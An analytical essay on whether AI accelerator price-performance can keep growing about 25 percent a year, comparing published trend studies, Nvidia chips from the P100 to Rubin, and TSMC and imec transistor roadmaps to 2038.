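Matrix units and shorter number formats improve price-performance, but they can postpone the plateau only if designers keep increasing the number of operations per transistor. The H100's 15-fold gain from ordinary FP32 to FP16 is equal to more than ten years of progress at the old growth rate of the fastest GPUs. Because buyers already have that gain, it raises the current speed and the eventual ceiling by the same factor and doesn't change the date of the plateau.

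The omissions therefore make Epoch AI's ceiling useless as a forecast of how fast AI chips can get, but they weaken the reasoning behind it less. Once transistor density stops rising, performance per dollar can grow only if each transistor does more work or silicon gets cheaper.

### Gains that can happen only once

Sceptics doubt that work per transistor can keep growing, because its recent growth came from changes that each have a limit. Number formats are the clearest example. Del Sozzo and colleagues date hardware support for FP16 in Nvidia's ordinary cores to 2016 and for 4-bit formats to 2024, so the shortest floating-point format halved twice in eight years. It can halve only twice more, to two bits and then to one. If AI models still worked with one-bit numbers, and each halving doubled speed and took another four years, shorter formats would add 19 percent a year until 2032 and nothing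 afterwards.

Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such cuts in numerical precision can continue. They criticise Huang's law, a popular estimate of Nvidia's progress named after the company's chief executive, for comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. That comparison gives a rate of progress nearly double the one they find.

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running AI models with fewer bits, has also become pessimistic. Dettmers (2026) recalls leaving that field in August 2024, partly because research on shorter number formats and other kinds of efficiency was "hitting diminishing returns". This is one expert's reason for changing fields and includes no measured rate, but Dettmers knows the subject well and says Nvidia built the findings of his earlier work into its Blackwell chips.

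In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers argued that physical limits, such as the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor, constrain further progress. Dan Fu, who works on software for AI chips, answered that developers still leave much of the existing performance unused. If chips reach 20 to 70 percent of their peak in training, perfect software would make them 1.4 to 5 times as useful. That would be a one-time gain, and it would not change peak FLOP/s per dollar.

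Giving more of a chip to specialised units can raise its speed only until those units fill it. If matrix arithmetic takes up 40 percent of a die, giving it the whole die would make the chip at most 2.5 times as fast and leave no room for anything else. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* explains that different kinds of arithmetic compete for the same limited area. Part of the progress in AI formats may therefore have come at the expense of others. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use became a lower priority for Nvidia and improved more slowly than the shorter formats.

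Package size is less strictly limited. Nvidia joined two dies in Blackwell after its single dies approached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can pattern at once. Future packages can hold more dies, but the buyer pays for each one.

Shorter number formats don't count towards the 25 percent claim, and larger packages count only if they reduce costs. That leaves fewer gains to continue than the headline figures include.

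### Whether new gains replace the old ones

CPUs illustrate Nesov's point that the long-run trend consists largely of one-time gains. Designers could simplify the instructions only once, and there was a limit to how much processors could gain by looking ahead in a program. Together with better manufacturing, such changes still supported 17 years of performance growth at 52 percent a year.

But the same example shows that one kind of chip can run out of large gains. When CPUs slowed down, fast progress continued on GPUs, which did a narrower range of work. Nesov's reply is therefore more convincing for computing as a whole than for accelerators. If accelerators slow down as CPUs did, the next gains may come from a machine that suits only some AI models, or from one that nobody sells yet.

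Comparing chips made on nearly the same process node could help settle this. When the node and number format are the same, most of any increase in speed per square millimetre has to come from design. The H100 and the B200 are such a pair, with a gain of about 12 percent a year by Dean's figures. One pair isn't enough to tell who is right, but later pairs should show similar gains if Nesov is. If the sceptics are right, the gains should shrink, or chips should improve in AI formats only by getting worse at something else.

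*The pace of progress 4 years later* acknowledges having overestimated how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem. Several new kinds of memory looked promising in 2021, but four years later little was heard of most of them, and the industry had mainly improved the technologies it already had. This counts against forecasts that rely on a long list of laboratory devices, but it also shows that ordinary engineering had more room for improvement than the 2021 forecast assumed. The review leaves open whether the roadmap's delays mean that shrinking has reached a plateau or that engineers keep finding easier ways to improve chips.

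### The slowdown that Grace reported in 2017

Researchers have reported a slowdown in price-performance before. Grace (2017) reported that the price of computing had been falling tenfold about every four years, but that a tenfold drop now seemed to take about twelve. That would mean annual growth in price-performance had fallen from about 78 percent to about 21 percent.

AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) estimated the recent rate from two sources. Launch prices and peak FP32 speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, suggested that performance per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year. Old copies of a website that ranked GPUs by benchmark score per dollar showed a tenfold gain every 12 years, or about 21 percent a year.

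Neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared them with older records, which measured performance differently. Grace warned that this difference in measurement might explain some of the gap, though she thought it probably did not. The team looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, and acknowledged that any errors they missed would therefore tend to make the results look plausible.

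The data covered only FP32 performance, so they also left out a change that was just beginning. Nvidia introduced its first matrix units in 2017, and much of the later progress in AI chips came from these units and from shorter number formats.

The choice of chips also affected the measured rate. In *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning had doubled every 2.1 years, or grown 39 percent a year. Its data start in 2010, so they include the years in which Grace had found slow progress. A developer who planned on Grace's rate in 2017 would have expected 3.2 times as much computation per dollar by 2023, compared with 7.2 times at Epoch AI's rate.

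Grace was still right that progress had slowed to less than a tenfold gain every four years. At 39 percent a year, a tenfold gain takes seven years, and even at the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, it takes almost six.

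## How fast accelerators have improved so far

The large studies published since 2022 all find that accelerator price-performance grew by more than 25 percent a year on average. Across Nvidia's newest chips, from the H100 to Rubin, it seems to have grown faster than 25 percent a year with 8-bit numbers but more slowly than that with 16-bit numbers.

### Growth over six years or more

Epoch AI's 2022 study covers 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers divided each GPU's peak FP32 speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year, which is almost exactly what Cotra assumed.

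Epoch AI's estimate of growth in GPU price-performance depended on which GPUs it counted. Among the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26 percent a year. The interval for that estimate runs from 22 to 31 percent, so growth may have been slightly below 25 percent. Among 26 GPUs common in machine learning research, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40 percent a year. Epoch AI suspected that this faster growth was partly due to researchers choosing better GPUs over time. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and thought anything outside two to three years implausible. That range corresponds to growth of 26 to 41 percent a year.

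Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, published a year later, covered 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. It also tracked energy efficiency, which grew 26 percent a year, and memory capacity and bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory), which each grew about 19 percent a year. Some chips, such as TPUs, had no sale price, so the researchers estimated one from cloud rental prices, assuming the cloud company kept a 40 percent margin.

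Both of these trends are for ordinary FP32 arithmetic and leave out matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues included matrix units by taking the highest 16-bit speed of each of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, whichever circuits produced it. Speed per chip grew 62 percent a year. Prices rose 15 percent a year and power 5 percent, so speed grew 41 percent a year per dollar and about 55 percent per watt. Adjusting prices for inflation, which they did not do, would add two or three percentage points to the growth rate per dollar.

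These higher rates include a large one-time gain. Nvidia's early GPUs had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speeds of those chips. Later GPUs added faster 16-bit arithmetic and matrix units, which raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14 percent a year. Without this gain, performance per dollar would have grown roughly 24 percent a year before adjusting for inflation and 27 percent after.

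*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fitted trends to 57 complete systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their 16-bit speed per chip grew 60 percent a year. That is well above the 38 percent the paper cites for AI chips in general, probably because the owners of the largest systems mainly bought the leading chips.

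Total performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew about 32 percent a year. The cost includes networking and other hardware but not buildings. Pilz and colleagues estimated many of the costs, and they expect 90 percent of their figures to be within a factor of three of the true values. Their data end before Blackwell chips became common.

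| Study | Sample | Measure | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 speed per dollar | 33% | 29–36% |
| | 57 best-value GPUs | FP32 speed per dollar | 26% | 22–31% |
| | 26 machine learning GPUs | FP32 speed per dollar | 40% | 25–57% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 to 47 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 speed per dollar | 39% | 27–54% |
| | | FP32 speed per chip | 35% | 31–39% |
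| | | FP32 speed per watt | 26% | 23–29% |
| | | Memory bandwidth | 19% | 15–26% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit speed per chip | 60% | 50–70% |
| | | 16-bit speed per watt, whole data centre | 34% | 25–43% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 to 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed per chip | 62% | 58–66% |
| | | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 38–44% |
| | | 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 52–59% |
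| | | Memory bandwidth | 23% | 20–25% |

The intervals are 95 percent for the 2022 study and 90 percent for the others. The intervals for Del Sozzo and colleagues are approximations based on their sample sizes and how closely the trends fit the data.

Speed per chip, price-performance and energy efficiency all grew by more than 25 percent a year in these samples, though FP32 energy efficiency barely exceeded that rate. Memory bandwidth mostly grew more slowly, except in Nvidia GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, where it has grown 27 percent a year since 2016, and in the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, where it grew 30 percent a year.

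Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their estimate of 41 percent a year in performance per dollar with 30 percent from Epoch AI's data on about 170 devices. They think Epoch AI gave too much weight to chips that few people use, and they object to its separate trends for ordinary circuits and matrix units, which share the limited space on a chip. Epoch AI's rate measures how fast one kind of circuit improved, while Del Sozzo's measures how much buyers gained if they switched to matrix units when these appeared. Epoch AI's rate is the safer guide for a forecast, because buyers can make that switch only once.

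### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The highest recent estimate is Epoch AI's 49 percent a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It measures what the average dollar bought in each quarter:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The average covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, each weighted by how much buyers spent on it. For example, if buyers spent $9 billion on a chip with a performance per dollar of 1 and $1 billion on a chip with a performance per dollar of 5, the average would be 1.4.

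Most chips have the same price throughout, but the H100's falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly averages, adjusted for inflation. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45 percent.

Nearly all of this growth came from the switch to Blackwell. Price-performance rose 6 percent a year before the switch and about 100 percent a year after it. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips made up almost 80 percent of the spending, and price-performance rose only about 2.5 percent from the previous quarter.

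A three-year period with one such change can't establish a trend. Suppose price-performance doubles in a single jump every three years and is flat in between, so that long-run growth is 26 percent a year. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with the jump in the middle would give 42 percent a year, while one fitted to the twelve quarters between two jumps would give zero. Epoch AI's interval doesn't account for this because it comes from resampling the same twelve quarters. It reflects how far they scatter around the trend, but not which product launches happened to fall within the period. Comparing only the first and last quarters in Epoch AI's data gives growth of 40 percent a year.

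The estimate also includes a gain from a shorter number format. On most of these chips, TPP is nearly the same across the shorter formats, but not on the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list a closely related chip, the B300, as about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. This makes the GB300's TPP about 50 percent higher at 4 bits than at 16, and Epoch AI's comparison with the P100 fits only the higher value. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's method lowers the estimated growth from 49 percent a year to about 40.

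Epoch AI's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are not comparable with its prices for Nvidia's, which include Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If an outside buyer had to pay twice Google's cost, the TPU's advantage would shrink to about 26 percent.

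This has had little effect on the growth rate so far. Nvidia's main chips alone give growth of 48 percent a year, or about 36 percent with the GB300 measured at 16 bits. But the effect could become larger if spending moved from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, because the average would then rise even if no chip improved.

### Nvidia's chips from the P100 to Rubin

Comparing individual chips at one number format avoids some of these problems. The next table gives peak 16-bit speeds without the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The speeds are for matrix units where the chip has them. Prices are approximate launch prices in 2025 dollars, mostly calculated from Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar.

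| Chip | TeraFLOP/s | Silicon, mm² | Power, W | Price | TeraFLOP/s per mm² | TeraFLOP/s per W | TeraFLOP/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 19 | 610 | 250 | $7,700 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 815 | 300 | – | 0.15 | 0.42 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 826 | 400 | $15,000 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 21 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 814 | 700 | $32,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 31 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,200 | $38,000 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 66 |
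| GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 | $42,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 60 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 1,700 | 1,800–2,300 | $63,000–95,000 | 2.4 | 1.7–2.2 | 42–63 |
| **Growth per year** | | | | | | | |
| P100 to Rubin | 71% | 11% | 22–25% | 23–29% | 54% | 37–40% | 33–39% |
| V100 to Rubin | 47% | 9% | 22–25% | – | 35% | 17–20% | – |
| H100 to Rubin | 42% | 20% | 27–35% | 18–31% | 18% | 5–12% | 8–20% |

The speed figure for Rubin comes from *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, in Tom's Hardware. The area figure assumes two dies of nearly the largest size that manufacturing equipment can pattern. The power range comes from unofficial reports in *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a page by the cloud company Vast.ai.

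Rubin's price is the least certain number in the table. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, gives analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a rack with Blackwell Ultra chips such as the GB300 and $6 to $9 million for a rack with Rubin chips. Both racks hold 72 GPUs, so the price per GPU rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.25, and the table scales up the GB300's price accordingly. The price of the chip alone may have risen by more or less than that of the rack. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that memory accounts for a large share of the cost.

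Over the decade, every ratio in the table grew by more than 25 percent a year. Much of that growth came in a single year, when the V100's matrix units made it more than six times as fast as the P100. From the V100 on, only speed and speed per square millimetre grew by more than 25 percent a year. From the H100 on, speed grew 42 percent a year, partly because packages got larger and used more power, but none of the three ratios reached 25 percent.

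At 16 bits, price-performance roughly doubled from the H100 to the GB200 and has probably stalled since. The GB300 costs more than the GB200 and is no faster at 16 bits. If the rack estimates are right, Rubin's 16-bit speed per dollar is between 29 percent lower and 7 percent higher than the GB300's. These estimates date from around launch, and prices may fall later, as the H100's did.

The improvement from the H100 to Rubin is larger with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. Rubin does 17.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, more than four times its 16-bit speed, while the H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

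| Growth per year, H100 to Rubin | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 42% | 72% |
| Speed per mm² | 18% | 43% |
| Speed per watt | 5–12% | 28–36% |
| Speed per dollar | 8–20% | 31–46% |

Both columns keep the number format fixed, as the 25 percent claim requires, but one supports the claim and the other contradicts it. Fixing the format excludes the gain from switching to shorter numbers, but still includes the gain from giving one format more of the chip's circuits. A 2019 AI Impacts study had a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, the study found that price-performance grew 17 percent a year in FP32, 26 percent in ordinary FP16, and 47 percent in FP16 with combined multiplication and addition, though Epoch AI thought the last figure was based on too few chips.

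In designing Rubin, Nvidia favoured number formats with fewer bits. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 62 percent more than the GB300, according to *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026). Its 16-bit speed is 60 percent higher, so each transistor does about as much 16-bit work as before, but its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB300's.

Other number formats have improved less. Nvidia's own figures for ordinary FP32 are 67 teraFLOP/s for the H100's generation, 80 for Blackwell and 130 for Rubin. Speed slightly less than doubled while the amount of silicon doubled, so speed per square millimetre fell. Ordinary 64-bit speed went from 34 teraFLOP/s in the H100's generation to 33 in Rubin. Sceptics would partly expect this, since Nvidia improved the chip for AI while other kinds of arithmetic stagnated or declined. Developers who can use 8-bit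 numbers still get a real improvement.

Energy efficiency looks better for whole data centres. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. Colossus, the largest system in Pilz and colleagues' data, needed about 1.5 kilowatts for each of its H100-generation chips. By that comparison, performance per watt grew about 24 percent a year at 16 bits and 51 percent at 8 bits over the four years between the two chips. Part of the gain probably comes from better power management, which Nvidia expects will fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power supply, according to ServeTheHome's conference report *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

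### Dean's projection for Rubin

Rubin's published specifications make it possible to check the projection behind Dean's 35 percent a year.

| Compared with the H100 | Dean's projection | Rubin at 16 bits | Rubin at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 times | 4.0 times | 8.8 times |
| Silicon area | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed per unit of area | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
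| Growth per year over three years | 35% | 25% | 62% |
| Growth per year over four years | 26% | 18% | 43% |

At 16 bits, Rubin is two-thirds as fast as Dean projected. But his forecast of total computing capacity is in H100-equivalents, which are based on TPP. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, which is more than he assumed.

He was nearly right about manufacturing. He expected the move to TSMC's N3 process to contribute a factor of 1.7, and Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell in a similar area. His error was mainly in predicting how Nvidia would use the extra transistors.

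The annual growth rate also depends on the dates used. Dean allowed three years between the two chips, counting from when each would be the standard one. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and Tom's Hardware expected deliveries of Rubin systems to begin in autumn 2026. Over those four years, even Dean's projection would have meant growth of only 26 percent a year.

### Peak and achieved performance

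All these rates are for peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia calculates peak speed at a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve 40 percent of the peak. If that share fell to 30 percent over ten years while peak speed grew 25 percent a year, achieved speed would grow only 21 percent a year.

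Memory often sets the limit. A chip's speed on a task is at most the smaller of two numbers:

- its peak FLOP/s
- its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte

At 16 bits, the H100 needs to do about 300 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed. Multiplying large tables of numbers, as in training, can reach that ratio, but generating text for a few users at a time can't, because the chip has to read the whole model from memory to produce each small piece of text. For such work, memory bandwidth is a better guide to speed than FLOP/s.

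In Del Sozzo's data, 16-bit speed grew 32 percent a year faster than bandwidth, so chips increasingly had to wait for data. Rubin partly reverses this trend. Its bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second is 6.6 times the H100's, or growth of 60 percent a year. At the estimated prices, bandwidth per dollar grew 22 to 35 percent a year. Rubin needs only about 180 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. It needs about 800 to reach its 8-bit peak, compared with 600 for the H100, so tasks limited by bandwidth will see less of Rubin's 8-bit gain than the peak figures suggest.

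Nvidia's headline figures for Rubin are much higher than any of the rates above. The company lists Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell at running models in 4-bit precision, but Rubin reaches that speed only by skipping zeros. Without skipping zeros, it is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 and 2.3 times as fast as the GB300.

Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports a still larger claim that this rack produces about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token. Such comparisons include the effects of faster memory, better links between chips and new software, so they can capture real benefits that peak FLOP/s leaves out.

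But the result depends heavily on the task. ServeTheHome reports that at the same conference Nvidia put the gain over the GB300 at 10 to 30 times, with larger gains at higher speeds per user. The older rack can serve very few users at once near its top speed, so the ratio there becomes very large even if the new rack is only moderately better on other work. A tenfold gain in two years, from the GB200 to Rubin, would be growth of more than 200 percent a year, but that rate would be a poor basis for forecasting computation in general.

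## How much further transistors can improve

TSMC's announced process nodes will raise logic density by about 7 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, and the most detailed research roadmap implies 9 or 10 percent a year until the late 2030s. Dean attributes past gains of about 25 percent a year to density. The energy used per operation is still far above its estimated physical limit, but chips would probably need a much lower voltage to approach it.

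### TSMC's nodes from N7 to A13

TSMC advertises each node by comparing it with an earlier one. In the next table, logic density covers only the circuits that compute. Mixed density covers a typical chip, which TSMC takes to be 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits. The speed and power columns are alternatives, because a designer can run a circuit faster at the same power or at the same speed with less power.

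| Node | Production | Compared with | Logic density | Mixed density | Speed | Power | Logic density growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 (2015) | 3.0 times | – | +30% | −55% | 44% |
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84 times | – | +15% | −30% | 36% |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6 times | – | +18% | −34% | 17% |
| N2 | 2025 | N3E | 1.2 times | 1.15 times | +10–15% | −25–30% | 10% |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P (2026) | – | 1.07–1.10 times | +8–10% | −15–20% | 3–5% (mixed, from N2) |
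| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23 times | 1.2 times | +10–15% | −25–30% | 7% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times | – | – | – | 6% |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | – | – | – | – | – |

The figures for A16 and later nodes are TSMC's own claims, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). For the earlier N3E node, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculated from circuit dimensions that logic is 1.56 times as dense as in N5, which roughly supports TSMC's claim of 1.6 times.

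Logic density grew 14 percent a year from N5 to N2, within the 10 to 20 percent that Dean expects through 2045. It will grow about 7 percent a year from N2 to A13 if TSMC keeps to its schedule. At that rate, if the price of silicon stays constant, other improvements would have to add 17 percent a year for total growth to reach 25 percent. That is well above the 10 percent that Dean attributes to chip design.

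TSMC now has separate nodes for phones and AI. Phone makers get a small improvement every year, such as A13 or N2U. N2U is a version of N2 due in 2028 with only 2 to 3 percent more logic density. AI chips get a larger step every two years, first A16 and then A12. TSMC hasn't published figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. Mixed density would then be about 1.3 times N2's by 2029, which is again 6 or 7 percent a year.

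Faster transistors could make up part of the difference. If a designer moved from N2 to A14 and used the whole speed gain, each square millimetre of logic would do 1.35 to 1.41 times as much work, or 11 to 12 percent more each year, but would also produce 23 percent more heat. If the designer kept the speed the same, heat per square millimetre would fall by 8 to 14 percent. Real chips will probably be between these two cases, so new nodes alone might add 7 to 12 percent a year to performance density.

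### On-chip memory

Every processor contains SRAM, fast memory that holds the data the logic is working on. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. WikiChip Fuse reported that the cell covers 0.021 square micrometres on both N5 and N3E. N3B, an earlier version of N3 with tighter dimensions, shrank the cell by only 5 percent, although TSMC had first announced a 20 percent gain in density.

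N2 did better. *The pace of progress 4 years later* puts the gain in SRAM density at just under 20 percent for both N2 and Intel's competing 18A process, but still describes such a small gain after so long as a major bottleneck.

If a fraction a of a chip is logic and the rest is SRAM, the density of the whole chip rises by

1 / (a / logic gain + (1 − a) / SRAM gain)

The next table applies this to a chip that is half logic and half SRAM on N5, using a gain of 19 percent for N2's SRAM.

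| Density gain | Logic | SRAM | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 1.6 times | 1.0 times | 1.23 times |
| N3E to N2 | 1.2 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| N5 to N2 | 1.92 times | 1.19 times | 1.47 times |
| Growth per year, N5 to N2 | 14% | 4% | 8% |

After the move to N3E, SRAM takes up 62 percent of this chip, up from 50 percent, so any later improvement in logic alone affects a smaller part of the chip.

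Peak speed suffers less than the table suggests. If the designer keeps the chip size and the amount of SRAM the same, the logic half holds 1.6 times as many arithmetic circuits on N3E, so peak FLOP/s per square millimetre also rises by a factor of 1.6. But on-chip memory per arithmetic circuit falls by 37 percent, so the chip has to fetch data more often from the memory stacks beside it, which takes time and energy.

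Nvidia's chips suggest that accelerators can get most of the gain in logic density. Rubin, made on N3, has about 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell in a similar area, well above the 1.23 times expected for a chip that is half logic and half SRAM. Poor SRAM scaling is therefore more likely to reduce the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice than to slow the growth of peak speed itself.

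A14 may also help. TSMC's figures of 1.23 times for logic and 1.2 times for a mixed chip imply that memory and analog circuits together shrink by a factor of about 1.17. Both figures are rounded, so the true gain for memory and analog circuits could be a few percentage points higher or lower.

### New transistor structures

Engineers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that they place in rows. The width of a cell depends mostly on the gate pitch, the distance between the centers of neighboring transistors' gates. The cell must be tall enough to fit two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. In a pair, one of the two is always off, so apart from leakage, current flows only while the circuit switches. Nearly all processors use this arrangement, which is called CMOS.

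Making cells narrower requires shorter gates, and shorter gates are worse at turning the current off. In a FinFET, the standard transistor from about 2011 through N3, the gate wraps around three sides of an upright silicon fin. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of flat sheets and wraps the gate around all four sides of each. This gate-all-around design leaks less and carries more current when on. Designers can also make the sheets wide for speed or narrow for low power.

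Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip makes cells shorter. In most chips, power enters from the front. It may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches the transistors, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). Some energy is lost on the way, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer thins the silicon and connects the power from behind. This is the main change in A16, which gains only 7 to 10 percent in density but uses 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed.

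The largest planned change is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, which stacks an n-type and a p-type transistor so that the pair no longer needs two strips of silicon with a gap between them. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, put the gain in density at about 1.5 times. CFETs stack transistors within one die, unlike advanced packaging, which stacks whole dies.

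CFETs are difficult to make because the manufacturer has to build the second transistor without damaging the one below and then connect wires to both. For this reason, imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers, considers mass production feasible only from a node it calls A7, in the early 2030s. Until then, imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* proposes using the forksheet, a gate-all-around transistor with an insulating wall that lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together.

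TSMC has built a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic circuit, and later a test circuit of about 1,000 transistors, compared with 336 billion in Rubin. Small test circuits usually come years before a product, so these are consistent with imec's date, but they provide little evidence of what CFETs will cost or how many defects they will have.

CFETs may not make chips faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of 15 inverters whose frequency shows how quickly the transistors switch. The researchers aimed to keep the frequency constant from A7 to A3, two nodes later, while the cells shrank and heat per unit of area stayed within a limit. At A7, the circuit matched N2's speed only after they reduced unwanted capacitance around the gates. Keeping the frequency constant required a forksheet version of the CFET at A5. At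 A3, it also required silicon with a different crystal orientation for one type of transistor, which raised the current by up to 20 percent.

If CFETs turn out this way, they will add density without the 10 to 15 percent speed gain that TSMC still advertises for N2 and A14. Performance density would then grow without the extra few percent a year that faster transistors could add this decade.

Further ahead, manufacturers may replace the silicon that carries the current with sheets of other materials a few atoms thick, which leak less at very short gate lengths. But Intel has made a silicon transistor with a gate 6 nanometres long that performs well, though researchers had long assumed that silicon would perform poorly below about 10 nanometres. Koch and Patel expect this result to delay the new materials, since nobody has found a way to grow them well across a whole wafer and chipmakers avoid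 risky changes while silicon still works.

### Roadmaps to 2038

In May 2026, imec published a roadmap for these changes. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives dates and dimensions for several of the nodes. The area of a simple cell scales with gate pitch times cell height, so the inverse of that product is a rough measure of logic density.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
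|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030 | 42 nm | 90 nm | 1.7 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The cell height for A10 comes from a separate imec article on the near-term roadmap, in which imec expects heights "as small as 90nm", so the A10 row may be optimistic. The A14 row implies a gain of 1.22 times over N2, almost exactly what TSMC advertises for its own A14 node.

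Gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030, which is also the median date at which transistors stop shrinking in Epoch AI's plateau model. But density keeps growing because cells get shorter. Density grows about 9 percent a year from 2026 to the A5 node, and 10 percent a year over the whole roadmap.

Accelerators usually use a node some years after it enters production. Rubin reached customers in 2026 on N3, and N3E had entered production in 2023. If that three-year gap lasts, an accelerator sold in 2036 will use a node from 2033, between A10 and A5. Its logic would be about 2.4 times as dense as Rubin's, which again works out to 9 percent growth a year. Other sources would have to supply the rest of the 25 percent, nearly 15 percent a year.

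Roadmaps describe targets that manufacturers often miss. The clearest example is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the industry uses to coordinate research. An earlier edition projected that wires would have a half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) of 8 nanometres in 2028. *The pace of progress 4 years later* notes that the newer edition moves this to 2033 and projects 7 nanometres for 2034. N2's wires have a half-pitch of 11 nanometres, so reaching 8 by 2028 would have required shrinking it about 10 percent a year from 2025, compared with 4 percent a year to reach 8 by 2033.

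The IRDS attributes the delay partly to better cell design and advanced packaging, which reduce the need for finer wires. Its examples include backside power, which shrinks cells without shrinking any single feature. This explanation fits imec's plan to shorten cells while keeping gate pitch the same. However, manufacturers would also look for alternatives if finer wires had become too hard to make.

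Dean based part of his forecast on ASML's High-NA machines, which can print features of about 8 nanometres in one exposure, compared with 13 for current machines. In imec's roadmap, chipmakers start using them at A14. TSMC plans to make A14, A13 and A12 without them because its engineers keep finding ways to avoid using them. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, called the tool "very, very expensive". TSMC could still use the machines to shrink transistors in the 2030s, though this might be expensive.

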